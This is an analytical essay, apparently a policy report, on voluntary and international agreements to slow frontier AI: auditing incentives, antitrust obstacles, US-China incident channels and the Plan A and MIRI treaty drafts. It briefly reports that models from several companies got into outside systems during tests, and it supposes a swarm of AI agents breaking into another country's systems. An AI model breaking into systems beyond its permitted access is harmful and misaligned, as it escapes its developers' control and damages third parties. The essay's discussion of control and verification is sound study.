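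Paying auditors by results can also backfire. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with an evolutionary model like the one above. If a government rewards auditors only for catching unsafe companies, companies learn to behave when auditors are trying hard. The auditors then earn nothing and stop investing in better methods, much as the Munich transport authority's checks stopped paying once passengers bought tickets. The paper recommends paying auditors all the time, except when they miss unsafe conduct that they should have caught.

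The Accord's largest gap is that it sets no consequence for a failure beyond expecting the company to fix the problem. In Han and colleagues' example, an unsafe developer still did better than a safe one even when it was found out every time. An audit that leads only to a private report to the board has even less effect than the loss of income in that model. The task force may add some pressure. It has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the warning states no penalty, so it is hard for a company to weigh against a known commercial gain.

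Opinions on the Accord differ mostly over whether it is only a first step. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path to self-regulation but finds that important questions remain unanswered. Amodei's description seems the fairest. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models got into outside systems during tests, so better internal controls would be worth having even without a slowdown. If the companies or Congress later adopted a limit on the speed of development, teams and auditors would already be in place to check it.

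### Slowing down without breaking competition law

Before adding a limit on speed, the companies would have to deal with American competition law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Agreements to produce less are among the clearest violations. A joint delay of new AI models could look much like the cartels Green and Porter studied, which limited production to keep prices high. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

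Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, and the court replied in effect that Congress, not the engineers, should decide whether competition was too dangerous. There is good reason for this attitude, because leading AI companies that slowed down together could also protect their profits and keep customers waiting for better products.

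Antitrust law makes it hard to follow the advice that game theory gives. A company can legally slow down by itself, but its rivals could then pull ahead. Promising to slow down if rivals do the same is much safer for the company, but the Federal Trade Commission has treated even an unaccepted invitation to collude as a violation. Each side might also want to see the other's planned training and release dates as evidence of restraint, but exchanging them can raise suspicion too.

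Legislation is the cleanest remedy. If Congress or a regulator sets the same speed limit for every company, the companies need no agreement with one another, and American law protects them when they jointly ask the government for such a rule. Amodei's November proposals take this route. A law could also add the penalties that the Accord lacks and cover companies that would never have signed it. But legislation takes time, and models may improve a great deal while Congress debates.

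Congress could instead pass a narrow exemption that allowed companies to coordinate on safety delays under a regulator's supervision. The Defense Production Act already allows something similar. Under it, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and give the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. However, the act is meant to increase supply, so using it to slow an industry down would stretch its purpose.

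Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. A favourable answer would help, but it would not stop customers or smaller rivals from suing for triple damages, and it would not bind European regulators. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. This gives the companies a direct way to raise the question, but his presence at their meetings does not give them immunity.

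In the meantime, companies face less legal risk if they agree on how to test models than if they agree on when to release them, because courts usually judge common technical standards more leniently than limits on output. For example, a standard could require an outside evaluator to finish certain tests before a company used a new model for its own research. This would slow everyone down somewhat, but each company would still set its own dates. The evaluator could confirm to the others that the tests were complete without sharing anyone's plans. But if companies chose the length of the tests mainly to delay one another, a court could still recognize that purpose.

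## Applying the tests to agreements between states

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit chips, training runs or the abilities of their models.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and issued no joint statement. Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited that summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI. Trade negotiators then discussed AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called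 candid and constructive.

The visit produced two nearly identical texts. The Chinese one, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the White House's text, which replaces "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

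Neither government defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

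It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked for a date, referred the question to another department. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders met on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against the risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. It lists no result from the dialogue.

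The following day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting includes no such agreement.

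| What the two sides announced | What it limits | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Nothing | Whether officials turn up |
| Channel for AI incidents | Nothing | Alerts it receives, but few of those withheld |
| Plan for a memorandum on military crisis communication | Nothing | Whether the two militaries sign it and answer calls |
| Human involvement in major military actions, as Bessent described it | How armed forces use AI | Almost nothing |

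### What a channel and a promise can do

A communication channel can be useful without limiting what either side builds. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 removed no missiles, but it let each side explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. The same kind of explanation could matter a great deal if a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese systems.

Every report reveals something about what a government's models can do, so a government has much more reason to report a system it cannot contain than one it has already shut down. The other side may also refuse the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said Beijing had declined a conversation between the two defence chiefs.

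玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described how the two governments could strengthen the channel. They would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Then they would settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Chinese negotiators told the account that they had too little time in September to discuss such details.

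The military promise is the only item that restricts what either country may do, and it would be extremely hard to check. A weapon can run the same software whether or not an officer approves each strike, and an officer who approves everything the software recommends is not really making the decision. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

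Inspection may be unnecessary for some decisions. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and no leader gains much by handing that decision to a machine, so the game is close to harmony. With drones and missile defences, however, a few seconds' delay can lose an engagement, so a side that removed its officers from the decision could gain an advantage over one that kept them. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise that covers only "major" actions leaves both sides free to remove their officers.

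### Two full proposals

Researchers have drafted agreements that go much further. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in *AI 2040* in July 2026, and MIRI published its draft agreement against superintelligence in November 2025. The table gives the main terms of both, using Gan's summary for Plan A.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | United States and China | A coalition led by the United States and China |
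| **When the frontier stops advancing** | 2035, after a deal in 2029 | When the agreement takes effect |
| **Limit** | AI at the level of top human experts | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring of runs above 10²² |
| **Chips** | Each side declares its computing power and inspectors count the chips | Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored site |
| **Training** | Only in audited clusters | Below the limit only |
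| **Research** | Open to the other side | No research that leads towards superintelligence or defeats the checks |
| **End** | 2040 | No fixed date |

MIRI's limit is very low. OpenAI probably used about 20 times as much computing to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe, but nobody could train a stronger one with today's methods.

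In the worked example that accompanies Plan A, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A government that believed this figure would prefer a safe mutual pause to racing alone unless it valued winning more than four times as much as restraint. So on the proposal's own numbers, most governments would be in a trust dilemma.

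In the same example, if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40%. Any government that valued winning more than 1.7 times as much as restraint would then prefer to race while its rival held back. Good domestic safety rules could therefore turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, so a negotiator would need stronger checks on a rival that had adopted them.

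MIRI's researchers are more pessimistic, and expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, the catastrophe is the same whether one government races or both do. A government that believes this can hold back without trusting its rival, because racing gains it nothing. The draft's inspections and penalties are there for governments that do not believe it, which are also the least likely to sign.

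**The order of steps.** Plan A leaves six years between the deal and the pause. Harack and colleagues estimate that checks on the work in data centres would take five years to develop, so neither side would have to stop before it could see whether the other had. But both would continue to advance in the meantime, and Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of agents within a year.

MIRI's draft would stop AI advances first, while inspectors still had to rely on cruder methods such as satellite images, sales records and visits. A country that found its rival still training could switch its own chips back on, which reduces the risk of stopping this early. The country would be more exposed if it had moved its chips into monitored sites while its rival's were still scattered, so the two should move matching shares at the same time.

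Both proposals have inspectors start with chips, which are the easiest thing to count. They differ in how much a cheater could do with the chips inspectors miss. By Parshall's figures, 16 H100s running for two years would complete about 8 × 10²³ operations, just under the threshold for MIRI's ban, so a cheater would need a second such site to break it. Extending Parshall's estimates for the United States implies that inspectors would have to make about 90,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding either site in time. That is three times as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make.

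Inspectors would not need to catch so small a breach, though. A cheater would have to exceed the limit many times over to build anything better than the models already in use. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 131 sites, which inspectors could find with about 2,650 visits a year. The low limit gives them a wide margin. Plan A has no such margin, because its pause begins with AI that already equals the best human experts. A cheater would need only a modest advance to get ahead, and could use that AI to make it.

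Plan A's open research would make it harder to hide a better algorithm, which counting chips cannot reveal. But it would also teach the follower whatever the leader knew. If openness made knowledge spread twice as fast, the follower in the simplest version of Gan's model would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. Openness therefore helps each side discover a breach but leaves less time to respond. The two governments could reduce this problem by making only new research open and keeping the methods behind existing models secret until the follower had caught up by agreed steps.

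Inspections under MIRI's draft would reveal fewer training methods, since companies would no longer be training frontier models. But enforcing its ban on research would be more intrusive in another way, because inspectors would have to know what individual scientists were working on and interview them. A government might fear that foreign agents would use those interviews to recruit its scientists.

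The obvious response to a breach under Plan A is to restart development, which is the response Gan assumes. MIRI's draft sets out escalating responses, from measures such as sanctions to sabotage and military force for the gravest threats. It would allow force even against countries that had never signed.

Whether this threat is credible depends on how dangerous the attacker is thought to consider AI. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping a forbidden project, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for the attacker, and the attack itself would mean an average loss of 5 from retaliation and the risk of war. Attacking is worthwhile only if the project has more than a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. MIRI's researchers would put the chance above 50%, but a president who put it at 10% would not attack a nuclear power, and the nuclear power would know this. The expected loss from attacking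 a small country would be lower, so the threat would be more credible, and small countries are likely to consider this unfair.

A planned pause of five years would be more than three times as long as Gan's main case can support. If computing power doubled every six months during the pause, each side would end with about 1,000 times as much as it had at the start, so the agreement would need to cap new chips as well as count chips.

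The fixed end date also makes cheating harder to deter as it approaches. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table, inspection reports come every six months, each period has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, and a detected breach means racing until the pause was due to end. An 18% chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating at the start, when nine more periods remain. The chance has to be 58% when two periods remain, and even certain detection is not enough when one remains. Both sides can foresee this, so the whole pause could unravel from the end, as gradual cuts do when both sides know which will be the last.

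A negotiator could avoid this by attaching a penalty that outlasts 2040, such as a loss of access to chips, or by making the restart depend on agreed safety results. MIRI's draft has no end date to unravel from, but its limit on training runs would become less effective as algorithms improved. If they improved by 50% a year, the pace Parshall assumes under a treaty, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after ten years what takes nearly 60 times as much computing today. At the current pace of improvement, the same gain would take less than four years. The draft therefore bans research as well as large training runs, but the research ban is the hardest part for inspectors to check.

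### Export controls and the counting of chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which gives China a reason to refuse a count of its chips. Inspectors would learn how many chips Chinese companies had obtained despite the controls, where they were, and how many China's own factories had made. American officials could use this information to tighten the controls. A promise not to do so would be hard to enforce, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in other kinds of arms control. This account of China's motives is an inference from its interests, since its foreign ministry has spoken about AI governance in much more general terms.

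The controls can also be traded. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States had eased its controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its own export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. In the earlier example of inspections that did more harm than good, each side gained 2 from restraint and lost 2.5 from exposure. The United States would probably lose less than that from a count of chips, because nobody is trying to cut off its supply. If it lost 1 and China lost 2.5, a US export concession worth between 0.5 and 1 would leave both better off.

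Licences for the H200 may no longer be worth that much. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, but that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own supply. He also said Washington had cut back Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries.

Restoring some of that access could be a better concession than selling chips. Chips that American companies have sold to China stay there after a breach and shorten the time left to respond, whereas the owner of a data centre can cut off a remote customer in minutes. Washington could offer access in return for a chip count and withdraw it as a penalty if inspectors found undeclared chips. China might reasonably object that it would come to depend on machines its rival could switch off.

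The longer the United States waits to make an agreement, the harder it will be to check a Chinese declaration. Nvidia's sales records can help while most of China's chips are American, but as Chinese factories make more of their own, inspectors will depend increasingly on records that the Chinese government controls. Bessent thinks those factories are "probably many years behind". If so, there is still time, but export controls give China a strong reason to catch up sooner.

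### Third countries

A deal between two countries can fail because of a third. In the earlier trust dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, each side had to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. Suppose the United States is 90% sure of China and 70% sure of another country that could do as much damage by racing. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that both countries hold back is 63%. That is below two-thirds, so the United States races, even though it would have held back if it faced either country alone.

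A country's lag behind the leaders gives only temporary protection. A country three years behind that advances at the leaders' former pace would catch up in the third year of Plan A's five-year pause. It could catch up sooner if it copied published models.

The best protection against new entrants is that nobody can race without chips, and a few countries control the supply. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore have to be part of an agreement from the beginning, even though neither is racing. Countries that host foreign data centres matter too. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, for example, the agreement must settle whether those chips count towards China's total. Otherwise, the Chinese and Malaysian governments could both leave them out.

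Washington and Beijing disagree about how other countries should join. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the September summit texts appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have a central role, but that China was willing to continue its talks with the United States (Xinhua). In November, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the ministry objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service. A club of supplier countries is the obvious way to control entry, but China would have to be a founding member because it already regards such a club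 as aimed at itself.

Other countries would also need a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Almost every country eventually joined. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and all three built them. Access to AI services from monitored data centres might persuade a country that wants the economic benefits, but it would do little to persuade one that fears for its security.

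### The case against trying

Many American officials think a deal would give up their country's lead. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails for this reason, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent calls the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers are already using.

The argument against slowing down alone is strong. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader adopts either a monthly ceiling on risk or a delay before new models can help with research, while the follower races. Both measures make the leader's programme safer but raise the risk to the world, because they slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. The delay resembles Amodei's proposed speed limit, so the effect of such a law in America could depend on what China does.

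The argument is much weaker against a mutual pause, because a pause leaves the leader ahead as long as both sides comply. If anything, that gives China a reason to refuse. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Chinese state-backed media described it as fearmongering that would help the United States, while Trump called such fears a conspiracy that would help China. They cannot both be right about the same proposal, but a badly drafted one could favor either country.

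A second objection is that China's political system would make cheating harder to expose. A Chinese state project would have much less to fear than an American company from journalists, lawsuits and employees, who can speak fairly freely in the United States. Suppose technical checks catch 40% of breaches in either country, and people independently reveal 40% of breaches in the United States but only 10% in China. The chance of detection is then 64% in the United States and 46% in China. If deterrence requires a 50% chance, the same technical checks would deter only the Americans.

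Raising the technical checks from 40% to 45% would bring the Chinese figure just above 50%. An agreement could set the number of visits to each country so that the chance of detection is the same in both. China would probably call unequal visits an insult, so it may be easier to give both countries the higher number. The Soviet Union, which was at least as closed as China is now, accepted American inspectors at a missile factory.

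Sceptics can also point to many failures, including the treaties on biological weapons and intermediate-range missiles. The closest precedent may be a 1946 offer that never became a treaty. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give them up once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere and could inspect it. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Each was asking the other to take the first large step, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. The two AI powers are much closer to parity, so they could move in small, matching steps, which was hardly possible when one side had all the bombs.

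Gan answers the sceptics by citing the Montreal Protocol, the nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement, all of which relied on terms that the parties could check. These examples are less encouraging than they look, because industry found substitutes for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted, while a government that gives up more powerful AI has no comparable substitute. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, and the United States has left it twice.

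Former American officials make a more modest case for AI safety talks, telling Chow that they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is as good a reason for China to be careful about what it discloses as it is for the United States to attend. But the two governments could agree on what counts as an incident, and how quickly to report it, without either side revealing a training method or giving up a chip. Such an agreement would also show whether they can keep a specific promise to each other about AI, which they have not yet had to do.
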